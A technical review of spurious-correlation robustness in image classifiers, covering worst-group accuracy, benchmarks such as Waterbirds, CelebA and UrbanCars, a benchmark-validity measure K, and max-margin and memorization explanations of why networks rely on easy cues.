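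Group DRO's results also depend on which settings developers try. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, it scored 89.0% on CelebA but only 78.6% on Waterbirds. They list the learning rate and batch size among the settings they searched, but not the strength of the weight penalty, and this omission may explain the low Waterbirds score.

### When other metrics get worse

Models with higher worst-group accuracy can do worse on other measures. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models, covering 20 methods and 12 datasets, and compared worst-group accuracy with other measures. As worst-group accuracy rose, group-balanced accuracy also rose, but worst-case precision tended to fall. A label's precision is the share of images given that label that really have it, and worst-case precision is the lowest precision of any label. They also report a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and calibration,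 which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Their CelebA results show both costs.

| Measure on CelebA | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 62.6% | 89.0% |
| Average accuracy | 95.1% | 91.4% |
| Worst-case precision | 76.4% | 61.5% |
| Calibration error | 3.3% | 8.0% |

The averages let us estimate what changed. The test set has 2,660 blond people and 17,302 others. Group DRO correctly identified about 130 more blond people than ERM, but it also mislabelled about 1,600 others as blond, compared with about 740 for ERM. These extra errors barely affect worst-group accuracy because they are spread over two very large groups. In a medical test, the same kind of error would mean calling back healthy patients unnecessarily.

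The trade-off that Yang and colleagues call fundamental does not appear in their Waterbirds results, where Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 78.6% and worst-case precision from 60.7% to 70.9%, and reduced calibration error from 12.9% to 9.1%. A likely reason is that half the landbirds in that test set are on water. A network that stops using the background no longer misclassifies them as waterbirds, so precision also improves. On CelebA, blond men are under 1% of the test set, so classifying them correctly does little to offset new errors elsewhere. Whether the trade-off appears therefore depends partly on the make-up of the test set, and developers should check precision on data with realistic proportions.

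Some papers, including *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025), also report the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. A small gap does not by itself mean a classifier is good, because one that is 60% accurate in every group has no gap.

### Objections to measuring by group

Worst-group accuracy can only reveal reliance on a cue that someone has labelled. Methods have become less dependent on group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) compares methods that need them for the training images, methods that need them only for validation, and methods that need none, but it scores all of them on groups defined in advance. Labelling only a test set often takes much less work (CelebA, for example, has about 20,000 test images and 163,000 training images), but someone still has to know which cues to label.

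The recorded cue does not have to be exactly right. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment, replacing the gender labels with labels for lipstick and four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% using gender and 37.8% for ERM. However, *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found across four datasets that some choices of groups performed worse than ERM, and that random groups generally did.

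Another complaint is that worst-group accuracy ignores every group but one. Raising the worst group from 60% to 65% counts as progress even if the other three fall from 99% to 66%. The measure works this way because it is meant to give a lower bound on accuracy when nobody knows what mix of images to expect. A developer who does know the mix should weight the groups by how common they are, and may reasonably prefer a classifier with lower worst-group accuracy. Most researchers also report average accuracy, as *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) does, and the average would reveal such a fall. Publishing the accuracy of every group would be better still, and with four groups it takes only one line of a table.

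Real photographs also vary in many respects. Crossing k two-valued attributes with two labels gives 2^(k+1) groups, so five attributes produce 64, and the groups quickly become small. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes a test set of 5,000 patients that includes 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and 6 Hispanic women over 80. With six patients, the standard error at 90% accuracy is 12 percentage points. The paper proposes fitting one regression model across the groups instead of scoring each one separately, and it reports reliable estimates for groups of fewer than 25 people.

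Developers can also cross only the cues they suspect. *Subgroups Matter* found that dividing groups more finely did not significantly change the results of bias mitigation. Still, testing one cue at a time is risky, because reducing a model's reliance on one cue can increase its reliance on another, as earlier work cited by Yang and colleagues found. UrbanCars, one of the benchmarks in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), tests for this by varying two cues together. The task is to tell city cars from country cars, and each picture has a city or country background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. That makes eight groups, including city cars shown in the country beside a cow.

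## Group-labelled image test sets and whether they agree

UrbanCars is one of several image collections that researchers built or adapted to measure how much a classifier relies on a known cue. Each collection records a label and a cue for every test image, but the researchers obtained their images in different ways, which affects what else changes along with the cue.

| Test set | Label | Cue | Images |
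|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | Cut-out birds on new scenes |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender, as recorded by annotators | Photographs |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | Photographs |
| NICO++ | Many kinds of object | Six contexts, such as grass or dim light | Photographs |
| Spawrious | Four breeds of dog | Scene, such as forest or snow | Generated pictures |
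| UrbanCars | City car or country car | Scene and a second object | Cut-out cars and objects on new scenes |
| CounterAnimal | Kind of animal | Usual or unusual background | Photographs |

### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds from two existing collections. The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and the scenes come from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of location. *Just Train Twice* (2021) lists the details of the construction:

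1. Seabirds, such as albatrosses, gulls and terns, count as waterbirds, and so do waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes. All other species count as landbirds.
2. Ocean and natural-lake scenes serve as water backgrounds, and bamboo and broadleaf forests serve as land backgrounds.
3. The makers cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto one of these scenes. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird got its usual background. In the validation and test sets, half did.

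| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

Pasting gives good control over the cue. Apart from chance differences, the two groups of waterbirds in the test set differ only in the background, so a large gap in accuracy between them is strong evidence that a classifier uses the background. Pasting also makes the pictures less realistic, because it produces combinations that are rarely photographed, such as an albatross in a bamboo forest.

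The balanced validation set is also unusual. The dataset's Hugging Face page repeats the makers' caution that developers would normally split off validation images at random from the training data. The makers balanced the set to compare methods under stable settings, so it has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. A random split of the same size would have about 14. Any method that tunes or trains on the balanced set therefore gets help that most real projects lack.

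Some researchers use a version of Waterbirds in which 100% of the training birds, rather than 95%, have their usual background. *AIM* (2025), for example, reports results on both versions. In the 100% version, the bird and the background predict the training label equally well, and methods such as Group DRO have no minority images to emphasize. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) measured how ERM's worst-group accuracy changes with the strength of the correlation.

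| Training birds on their usual background | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, worst-group accuracy | 84.4% | 83.4% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 48.7% | 30.3% |

Most of the fall comes after 95%, as the number of exceptions in a training set of this size drops from about 240 to 48 and then to none. A result on the standard version is therefore a poor guide to performance on a collection with almost no exceptions. Last-layer retraining on balanced held-out images still reached 83.3% on the 100% version.

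Waterbirds suits classifiers that train on its skewed images, where 95% of the birds appear on a matching land or water background. *SpurLens* (2025) argues that Waterbirds is a poor match for general image-text models used without further training, because they are not trained on this pairing. All the models the paper tested still showed significant gaps between backgrounds, which must come from their earlier training.

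### Label errors in Waterbirds

*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) reported two faults in Waterbirds. Some of the background scenes already contained birds, so a picture labelled "landbird" might also show a waterbird. Some landbirds were also labelled "waterbird" because their species names resembled those of waterbirds.

The second fault persists in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026). Its species list marks the Eastern Towhee, Western Meadowlark and Western Wood Pewee as water species, but the Green-tailed Towhee as a land species. The first three also live on land. A program that searched the names for "tern" probably mislabelled them because it also matched "Eastern" and "Western".

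CUB has about 29 test images per species, so these three species account for roughly 87 of the 1,284 test images labelled as waterbirds, or 7%. A classifier that identified every bird correctly would score about 93% on the two waterbird groups. The best worst-group scores on Waterbirds are around 91%, so there may be little real improvement left to measure. A network can still exceed 93% by learning the labelling errors, because the training set mislabels the same species.

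After Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed the pictures with extra birds and corrected the labels, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%. They compare this with the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for the original version. The corrections probably do not explain the whole difference, because other researchers' ERM networks have scored between about 64% and 71% on the uncorrected images. A controlled comparison would train the same network with the same settings on both versions. On the corrected images, Group DRO scored 89.3%, only 8.5 points above ERM.

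CUB also contains species labelling errors. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a study of fine-grained visual classification, corrected them and removed 252 images whose true species was not among CUB's 200 species. These errors should matter less for Waterbirds, because confusing two species of gull leaves the label "waterbird" unchanged.

### CelebA

CelebA has 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Sagawa and colleagues took blond hair as the label and gender as the cue, which gives four groups in the training set:

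| Recorded gender | Blond | Not blond | Share blond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 22,880 | 71,629 | 24% |
| Men | 1,387 | 66,874 | 2% |

In this dataset, 94% of the blond people are women, but only a quarter of the women are blond. Women also make up slightly more than half of the people without blond hair. Some recent papers misdescribe this correlation. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) describes most of the women as blond, and *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) describes most of the people without blond hair as men.

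The background alone gives the right answer for 95% of the Waterbirds training images, but gender is a weaker cue in CelebA. A classifier that used only gender would do best to answer "not blond" for everyone, which would be right for 85% of the training images and wrong for every blond person. Gender becomes useful when the hair is hard to judge. Based on gender alone, the odds of "blond" are about 1 to 3 for a woman and 1 to 48 for a man, so a classifier that uses gender may call the same light-brown hair blond on a woman and not blond on a man.

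CelebA can test a cue that appears on the same face as the labelled attribute, so cropping out the background would not remove it. But the photographs were not controlled for other differences, so blond men and blond women may also differ in hair length, lighting or label accuracy. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness* notes that some of the labels are wrong.

### Natural contexts and generated scenes

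MetaShift and NICO++ use ordinary photographs sorted by context. In the usual version of MetaShift, most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing* gives the size of this version as 3,499 images. Unlike pasted pictures, the photographs show animals where people photographed them. But a dog outdoors may also be further away, moving or partly hidden, so a gap in accuracy between contexts could have several causes.

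The name MetaShift covers more than one test. In the version that *DDB* (2025) uses, the training dogs appear with benches and bikes and the cats with beds and sofas, and the correlation is absent from the test set. Coloured MNIST also has more than one version. In one, the task is to tell whether a digit is below 5, and a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a classifier that relied only on the digit's shape would have an expected accuracy of at most 75%. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* uses one with five classes. Scores reported under the same name are comparable only if the versions match.

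NICO++ covers common objects, plants and animals in six contexts: autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water. Pairing its many classes with these contexts gives a broader test, with far more groups than the four in Waterbirds. But some groups are small, and a low worst-group score may come from one difficult class in one context. The contexts also overlap, since a dog on grass is usually outdoors.

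Spawrious avoids the shortage of unusual photographs by using an image generator, which can produce any number of pictures of each combination of dog breed and background. In its one-to-one version, each breed has its own background in training, such as corgis in forests and dachshunds in snow. In its many-to-many version, several breeds share several backgrounds. Both versions change the pairings at test time, so a classifier that relies on the background will tend to choose the wrong breed. However, the generator may draw a breed differently against different backgrounds, which would change the core feature along with the cue.

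CounterAnimal (2024) uses natural photographs and sorts pictures of each kind of animal by background, for example polar bears on snow and polar bears on grass. Because the backgrounds were chosen using a CLIP model's errors, the set is better for testing whether CLIP relies on backgrounds than whether it does so more than other kinds of model.

### UrbanCars and the problem of two cues

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues built each UrbanCars image by placing a cut-out car in the centre of a scene and a second object to its right. Sedans and hatchbacks count as city cars, and trucks and vans as country cars. City scenes include alleys and crosswalks, and country scenes include forest and field roads.

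In the training set, the scene matches the car in 95% of the pictures, and so does the object. Within each type of car, the two cues are independent, so both match in 90.25% of the pictures, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. All eight groups are equally common in the validation and test sets.

Li and colleagues report how far accuracy drops from its average on the training mix when one or both cues are unusual. Subtracting these drops from the average gives the accuracies below.

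| Method and cue labels used in training | Training mix | Unusual scene | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, none | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, scene only | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object only | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

Suppressing the labelled cue made the network rely more on the other one. When Group DRO had only the scene labels, the drop for an unusual object grew from 11.3 to 26.9 points. When it had only the object labels, the drop for an unusual scene grew from 15.4 to 31.4 points. A method that trains on equally sized groups had an even larger drop for an unusual scene, 60.2 points, when it used only the object labels.

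This result arises because the makers set the object to match the car in about 95% of the pictures, even within each group defined only by car and scene. A classifier that relied only on the object would therefore be about 95% accurate in all four groups, so Group DRO would do little to correct it.

Worst-group accuracy can hide an increased reliance on the object. With scene labels alone, Group DRO raised accuracy on pictures with two unusual cues, which are usually the hardest, from about 29% to 40%. A developer who looked only at the worst group would see just the improvement. Reporting the accuracy drop for each cue separately would reveal the increased reliance.

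Methods without cue labels had similar trouble. *Just Train Twice* trains one network briefly, then a second with more weight on the images the first got wrong. When the first network trained for one pass through the data, the final network relied less on the scene than ERM did, but more on the object. When the first trained for two passes, the final network relied more on the scene and less on the object, with drops of 23.3 points for an unusual scene and 5.3 for an unusual object. Li and colleagues attribute this to the order in which a network learns the cues. After one pass, ERM's predictions matched the scene in 82.6% of validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%.

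Their own method lost only 2.1 points for an unusual scene, 2.7 for an unusual object and 5.9 for both. It trains separate last layers on differently altered images and combines their predictions. It needs no cue label for each image, but the developer must know which kinds of cue to alter. On UrbanCars, the method swapped scenes and objects between city and country cars. This closely matches how the test set was made, so the method may do less well where cues are harder to swap.

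The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues noticed that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, so they made a test set, ImageNet-W, by adding a similar watermark to every validation picture. With standard training, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points. Training on images with altered textures reduced reliance on texture but increased this gain to 36 points. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the six-point difference amounts to three carton pictures. Across all classes, altering textures increased the watermark's effect on accuracy by only half a point.

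### Do the benchmarks agree?

If these test sets measure the same ability, methods that do well on one should usually do well on the others. In September 2024, Bell and colleagues checked this by using scores that Yang and colleagues had published to calculate the correlation between methods' worst-group accuracies on each pair of benchmarks. The correlation was only mildly positive between Waterbirds and CelebA, and it was negative between Waterbirds and NICO++. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++.

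Average worst-group accuracy was 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, and the standard deviation between methods was about 6 points on both, so uniformly high scores do not explain this disagreement.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark:

1. ERM must fail on some groups. They measure this by the standard deviation of an ERM network's accuracy across groups.
2. The benchmark must distinguish between methods. They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
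3. The benchmark must agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones. Psychologists and social scientists call agreement between tests of the same thing convergent validity.

The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. A common choice is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the cue reduces uncertainty about the label. But it depends only on the recorded labels and cues, not on the images or the model. Replacing every Waterbirds background with random noise while keeping the "water" and "land" records would leave the mutual information unchanged, even though no classifier could then use the background.

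### How K works

Bell and colleagues instead train two networks that differ only in how they weight the training images. The first uses ERM. The second gives image i, which belongs to a group with n_g of the N training images, the weight

$$w_i = \frac{N}{n_g},$$

so that every group has the same total weight. They then compare the two networks on the worst test group:

$$K = \log \frac{P\big(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{\text{RW}}\big)}{P\big(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{\text{ERM}}\big)}$$

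Here X and Y are the images and true labels in the worst group, M_RW is the reweighted network and M_ERM is the ERM network. K is high when the reweighted network gives the true labels much more probability than the ERM network does, and close to zero when reweighting makes no difference. K is negative when reweighting worsens predictions for the worst group.

The small size of the K values suggests that they are averages per image with natural logarithms. If so, the reweighted network typically gives the true label about 3.7 times as much probability as ERM does on Waterbirds (K = 1.32), about 11 times as much on CelebA (K = 2.39), and about 0.6 times as much on NICO++ (K = −0.47).

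K changed as intended when Bell and colleagues altered the benchmarks. It rose when they strengthened the spurious correlation in Waterbirds or CelebA. Adding noise to the birds also raised it, because the background became more useful by comparison, while adding noise to the backgrounds lowered it. Replacing the reweighted network with Group DRO gave almost the same values of K (correlation 0.97). Changing the learning rate or batch size also barely changed how the benchmarks compared.

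They also made two new image sets as checks. Citybirds has the same design as Waterbirds but uses urban and rural scenes, and its K was also 1.32. Animals vs. Plants uses photographs from Asia and Europe, with the continent as the cue. The continent is hard to recognize from the picture, and K was only 0.22.

### Which benchmarks meet the requirements?

Bell and colleagues scored convergent validity by plotting each benchmark's agreement with the others against the difference in K and measuring how steeply agreement declines. A good benchmark should agree less as the difference grows, so a higher score is better. The table shows their results for eight of the image benchmarks.

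| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups under ERM | Spread between methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
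| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |

CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays labelled by whether there is any finding, and the cues are the patient's race and gender. ImageNetBG contains the nine classes of ordinary photographs from *Noise or Signal*.

ImageNetBG met none of the requirements, partly because the version Bell and colleagues tested has no background labels, so its groups were the nine classes. This result does not count against the other test sets in *Noise or Signal*, which replace or remove the background. Animals vs. Plants and MultiNLI (a text benchmark) met the first two requirements but not the third. Bell and colleagues stress that MultiNLI was never meant to test for spurious correlations.

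The boundary between valid and invalid benchmarks is unclear, partly because Bell and colleagues give no cut-off for any of the three measures. MetaShift counts as valid because its convergent validity is higher than that of Animals vs. Plants, although it separates methods no better and has a slightly lower K. Each decline is also based on only a few other benchmarks. Including Citybirds probably raised the score for Waterbirds, since Citybirds is a close copy of it and should have a similar K and rank methods similarly.

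The third test is also partly circular. K measures how much reweighting improves on ERM in the worst group, and both methods are among the 22 that Bell and colleagues used to measure agreement. Benchmarks with similar K will therefore tend to agree at least a little on how these two methods compare. The other 20 methods make the test more informative, but several of them also rebalance groups.

Bell and colleagues' new runs also changed some of the rankings. Last-layer retraining had been best on Waterbirds in the earlier results, but LISA, a method that mixes training images, now came first with 86.98%. Eight different methods came first across the nine image benchmarks, which include NICO++. Bell and colleagues single out Group DRO, reweighting groups, sampling groups equally often, and retraining the classifier on balanced data as methods that did well on almost every benchmark without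 often coming first.

### Choosing a method by the most similar benchmark

To choose a method for a new dataset, a developer can compute its K, find the most similar valid benchmark, which is the one with the closest K, and use the method that did best there. Bell and colleagues tested this advice on eight image datasets by treating each in turn as the new one. They compared it with two simpler strategies. One was to use the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which was Group DRO. The other was to use the method with the best average over only the valid benchmarks, which was ReSample, a method that draws every group equally often.

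One of the eight datasets, Dollar Street, contains photographs of household objects from around the world. It had not been used to judge the benchmarks. The task has 42 classes, and the groups are geographic regions. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of each chosen method.

| New dataset | Best average, all benchmarks | Best average, valid benchmarks | Best on closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
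| CelebA | 87.22% | 85.37% | 87.41% |
| CheXpert | 71.82% | 74.21% | 73.95% |
| Citybirds | 89.46% | 88.16% | 88.52% |
| Coloured MNIST | 70.83% | 70.99% | 71.09% |
| MetaShift | 75.90% | 80.00% | 72.31% |
| NICO++ | 33.33% | 35.56% | 35.56% |
| Waterbirds | 84.79% | 85.57% | 86.68% |
| Dollar Street | 58.65% | 58.81% | 59.25% |

The closest-benchmark strategy gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, including a tie on NICO++, where both of the better strategies chose ReSample. Its four clear wins were by 0.10 to 1.11 points, but it lost by 7.69 points on MetaShift. Averaged over all eight datasets, it scored 71.8%, compared with 72.3% for using the valid benchmarks and 71.5% for using all benchmarks.

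Most of these differences are too small to be conclusive. The MetaShift scores exactly match what three runs on a worst group of 65 images would produce. If the group is that small, the loss on MetaShift comes from about five images per run, and a score near 80% has a standard error of about 5 points. Without MetaShift, the closest-benchmark strategy would have the highest average. The NICO++ scores fit a worst group of 15 images. If that is the group's size, ReSample's lead over Group DRO comes from one image in one of the three runs.

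The closest benchmark to a dataset can still be very different from it. The closest valid benchmark to MetaShift was Coloured MNIST, with a K of 0.80 against 0.18, and coloured digits seem unlikely to be a good guide to photographs of cats and dogs. Waterbirds and Citybirds, which are near copies, were each other's closest benchmark, but few developers will have a benchmark that similar to their own dataset.

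The comparison was also biased in the other direction, towards the simpler strategies, because the two averages seem to have included the dataset standing in for the new one. Bell and colleagues write only that choosing by the closest benchmark "may improve performance". The advice to leave invalid benchmarks out of the average is better supported, since ReSample beat Group DRO on six of nine datasets, including one text dataset, though most of the margins were small.

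Computing K requires cue labels for the training and test images, so the strategy does not help a developer who has not identified the cue. Errors in those labels make K less reliable. K also depends on the network. Bell and colleagues used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, so they could not compare K between images and text. A frozen backbone with different pretraining could have a different K on the same images, which might change the choice of benchmark.

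A low K can still be useful because it suggests that a gap between groups has a cause other than spurious correlation. Dollar Street has a low K, although image classifiers often do worse on pictures from non-Western regions. Bell and colleagues therefore question whether methods designed for spurious correlations are the right way to reduce that gap. NICO++'s negative K has a similar implication. Reweighting made predictions for its worst group worse, perhaps because very small groups received very large weights.

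### The objection to CelebA, and newer tests

CelebA did well on all three requirements, but Bell and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using it as a benchmark. Annotators labelled each celebrity as male or female based on appearance. Bell and colleagues argue that using these labels in a standard test reinforces ideas about gender that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

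Bell and colleagues object to the gender labels in CelebA, not to the output of the hair classifier, which they acknowledge never predicts gender. Researchers do need labels for sensitive attributes to detect unequal performance, but they could collect them with care, perhaps by asking the people in the pictures, and don't need CelebA in particular. Giving up CelebA would still be a loss, because the other common image benchmarks mostly test backgrounds and few test a cue in the same object as the label.

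The objection has had little visible effect on practice. *SAGE* (2026) still calls Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift standard benchmarks, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* also uses CelebA, two years after Bell and colleagues published their study. Researchers still use Waterbirds despite its label errors and MetaShift despite its low convergent validity.

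*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checks 56 AI benchmarks against one another. It also tests discriminant validity, which means that benchmarks for different abilities should not agree too closely. A similar check would be useful for spurious-correlation benchmarks, where a high score could reflect a good backbone as much as a good correction method.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) objects that group-labelled benchmarks cover few tasks and assume that researchers already know the misleading cue. Its own test, SpuriVerse, covers many kinds of cue and is designed for large models that answer questions about images. The best model tested answered 37.9% of the questions correctly. SpuriVerse is therefore better for finding out whether general models rely on misleading cues, while Waterbirds and UrbanCars are better for measuring how much a classifier's accuracy depends on one particular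 cue.

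## Why training settles on the easier cue

Apart from labelling errors, the bird determines the label in every Waterbirds training image, so a network could bring its training loss to zero using the bird alone. Networks trained with ERM still use the background. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules when several rules fit the data.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extreme example published by Shah and colleagues in 2020. They trained networks on images that each joined two pictures. One class paired a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half alone was enough to identify the class. Every network relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the car for a truck did not change the prediction. Larger networks and stronger regularization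 made no difference.

Researchers have no single definition of "simple" for a deep network, but they have a precise one for a linear classifier. The linear case is useful in its own right because it covers both the last layer of a network and linear probes.

### The max-margin classifier

Let image i have a feature vector x_i and a label y_i of +1 or −1. A linear classifier with weights w computes the score w · x_i and predicts its sign. The image's margin is y_i (w · x_i), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The data are linearly separable if some w gives every image a positive margin, which is usually the case when there are more features than images.

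Logistic regression minimizes the average of log(1 + e^(−margin)). On separable data this loss has no minimum, because doubling the weights of a classifier that gets everything right always lowers it. Gradient descent therefore keeps lengthening w, but the direction of w settles down. It approaches the direction of the max-margin classifier, which solves

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

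The distance from the dividing line to the nearest image is 1/‖w‖, so the shortest w leaves the widest gap between the classes.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show which features this rule favours. Subtract the mean from each feature. Let u_k be the principal directions of the data, which are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and let λ_k be the variance along u_k. Now rescale the weights:

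$$v_k = \sqrt{\lambda_k}\,(u_k \cdot w).$$

This is the weight along direction k times the standard deviation of the data in that direction, so v_k measures how far the direction typically moves the score. The directions are perpendicular and have length 1, which gives

$$\|w\|^2 = \sum_k (u_k \cdot w)^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

Directions with no variance drop out, because weight there would lengthen w without changing any margin.

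Each direction's term in the sum is divided by the variance along that direction. Moving the score by one unit therefore adds 1 to the sum through a direction with variance 1, but only 0.04 through a direction with variance 25. As a result, among classifiers that fit every training image, the max-margin rule tends to favour directions in which the images differ most. An ordinary penalty on large weights has the same effect because it is proportional to the same sum.

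### A worked case

Suppose there are 1,000 training images, and the core feature equals the label. The cue is five times as large, either +5 or −5. It has the same sign as the label in M majority images and the opposite sign in m minority images. Each image also has its own noise vector, which stands for details found in no other image, such as the exact pattern of the waves. The noise vectors are orthogonal to one another, and each has a squared length of 400.

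Let a be the weight on the core feature and s the amount that the cue contributes to the score. The cue's weight is then s/5, which adds s²/25 to the squared norm. Together, the core feature and cue give a majority image a margin of a + s and a minority image a margin of a − s. The noise must supply the rest of the required margin of 1. Supplying an amount r through a noise vector of squared length 400 costs r²/400, and because the vectors are orthogonal, it changes the score of no other image. This amounts to memorizing the image. The total to minimize is

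$$a^2 + \frac{s^2}{25} + \frac{M}{400}(1-a-s)^2 + \frac{m}{400}(1-a+s)^2.$$

With 950 majority and 50 minority images, setting the two derivatives to zero gives

$$3.5a + 2.25s = 2.5, \qquad 2.25a + 2.54s = 2.25,$$

and the solution is a = 0.336 and s = 0.588. Substituting these values back gives 2.50 and 2.25, as required. The noise has to supply a margin of about 0.08 for each majority image and 1.25 for each minority image. Both amounts are positive, so no image has more margin than it needs, and the formula does give the max-margin classifier.

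A new image has new noise, orthogonal to all the noise seen in training, so only the core feature and the cue affect its score.

| Minority images in 1,000 | Core weight a | Cue contribution s | Margin, new majority image | Margin, new minority image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.92 | −0.25 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.07 |

A classifier trained with 50 minority images gets new minority images wrong, and one trained with 100 gets them barely right, although both are right on every training image. The switch from wrong to right comes at about 86 minority training images.

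The core feature is never wrong, but training does not rely on it alone because other solutions have smaller squared norms. With 50 minority images, the squared norm is 1 for the core feature alone, 0.71 for the core feature with some noise, and 0.51 for the cue with some noise. The last value is lower because the cue adds little to the norm and only 50 images need much memorizing. The best mixture of the core feature, the cue and noise has a squared norm of 0.34.

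The result depends heavily on how easy memorization is. With 50 minority images, halving the length of the noise vectors raises the core weight to 0.66 and lowers the cue's contribution to 0.31, while doubling it gives 0.13 and 0.74. With no noise at all, the smallest weights that give every image a margin of 1 are a = 1 and s = 0, so the cue has no influence. The size of the cue matters less once it is larger than the core feature. With 50 minority images, a cue just over 1.5 times as large makes the classifier get new minority images wrong, but with 100, no cue is large enough to do so.

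*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) tracks how a model learns with and without noise when a cue, scaled up five times, matches the label in 90% of examples. Without noise, the model first learned the cue, then shifted to the core feature to fit the exceptions. With noise, it memorized the exceptions and kept relying on the cue, because memorizing them removed the training loss that would have corrected it.

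### Memorization and model size

A model can memorize its training images only if it has enough parameters or features. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether larger models therefore do worse on minority groups in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). They weighted the training images so that every group counted equally, and varied only the size of the model.

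On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit every training image exceeded 60%. The Waterbirds models were linear classifiers trained on random projections of frozen features from a pretrained network, with the number of projections setting the model's size. Worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 projections, but at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit the training set perfectly. Average error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

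One explanation is that training favours the solution that memorizes least. A classifier that uses the cue has to memorize only the minority images. In the theoretical setting behind this explanation, the core feature is noisier than the cue, so a classifier that uses the core feature has to memorize a fixed fraction of all the images. When the minority is small enough, using the cue requires less memorization.

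Simulations supported this account. When Sagawa and colleagues made the groups equal in size, or replaced the cue with noise, larger models no longer did worse. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) looks for memorization inside trained networks and reports a small set of neurons that strongly affect training accuracy on minority images but have little effect on majority images.

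The same reasoning explains why giving minority images more weight does not help a large model. Weighting changes how much each image counts in the average loss, but the max-margin problem does not use that average. It only requires every image to reach a margin of 1. Removing majority images does change the problem. In the worked case, keeping only 50 of the 950 majority images gives a = 0.2 and s = 0, so the model classifies new minority images correctly. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced CelebA this way, they kept 3.4% of the training images, and a large network had a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best small network trained on all the images with reweighting had a worst-group error of 25.6%.

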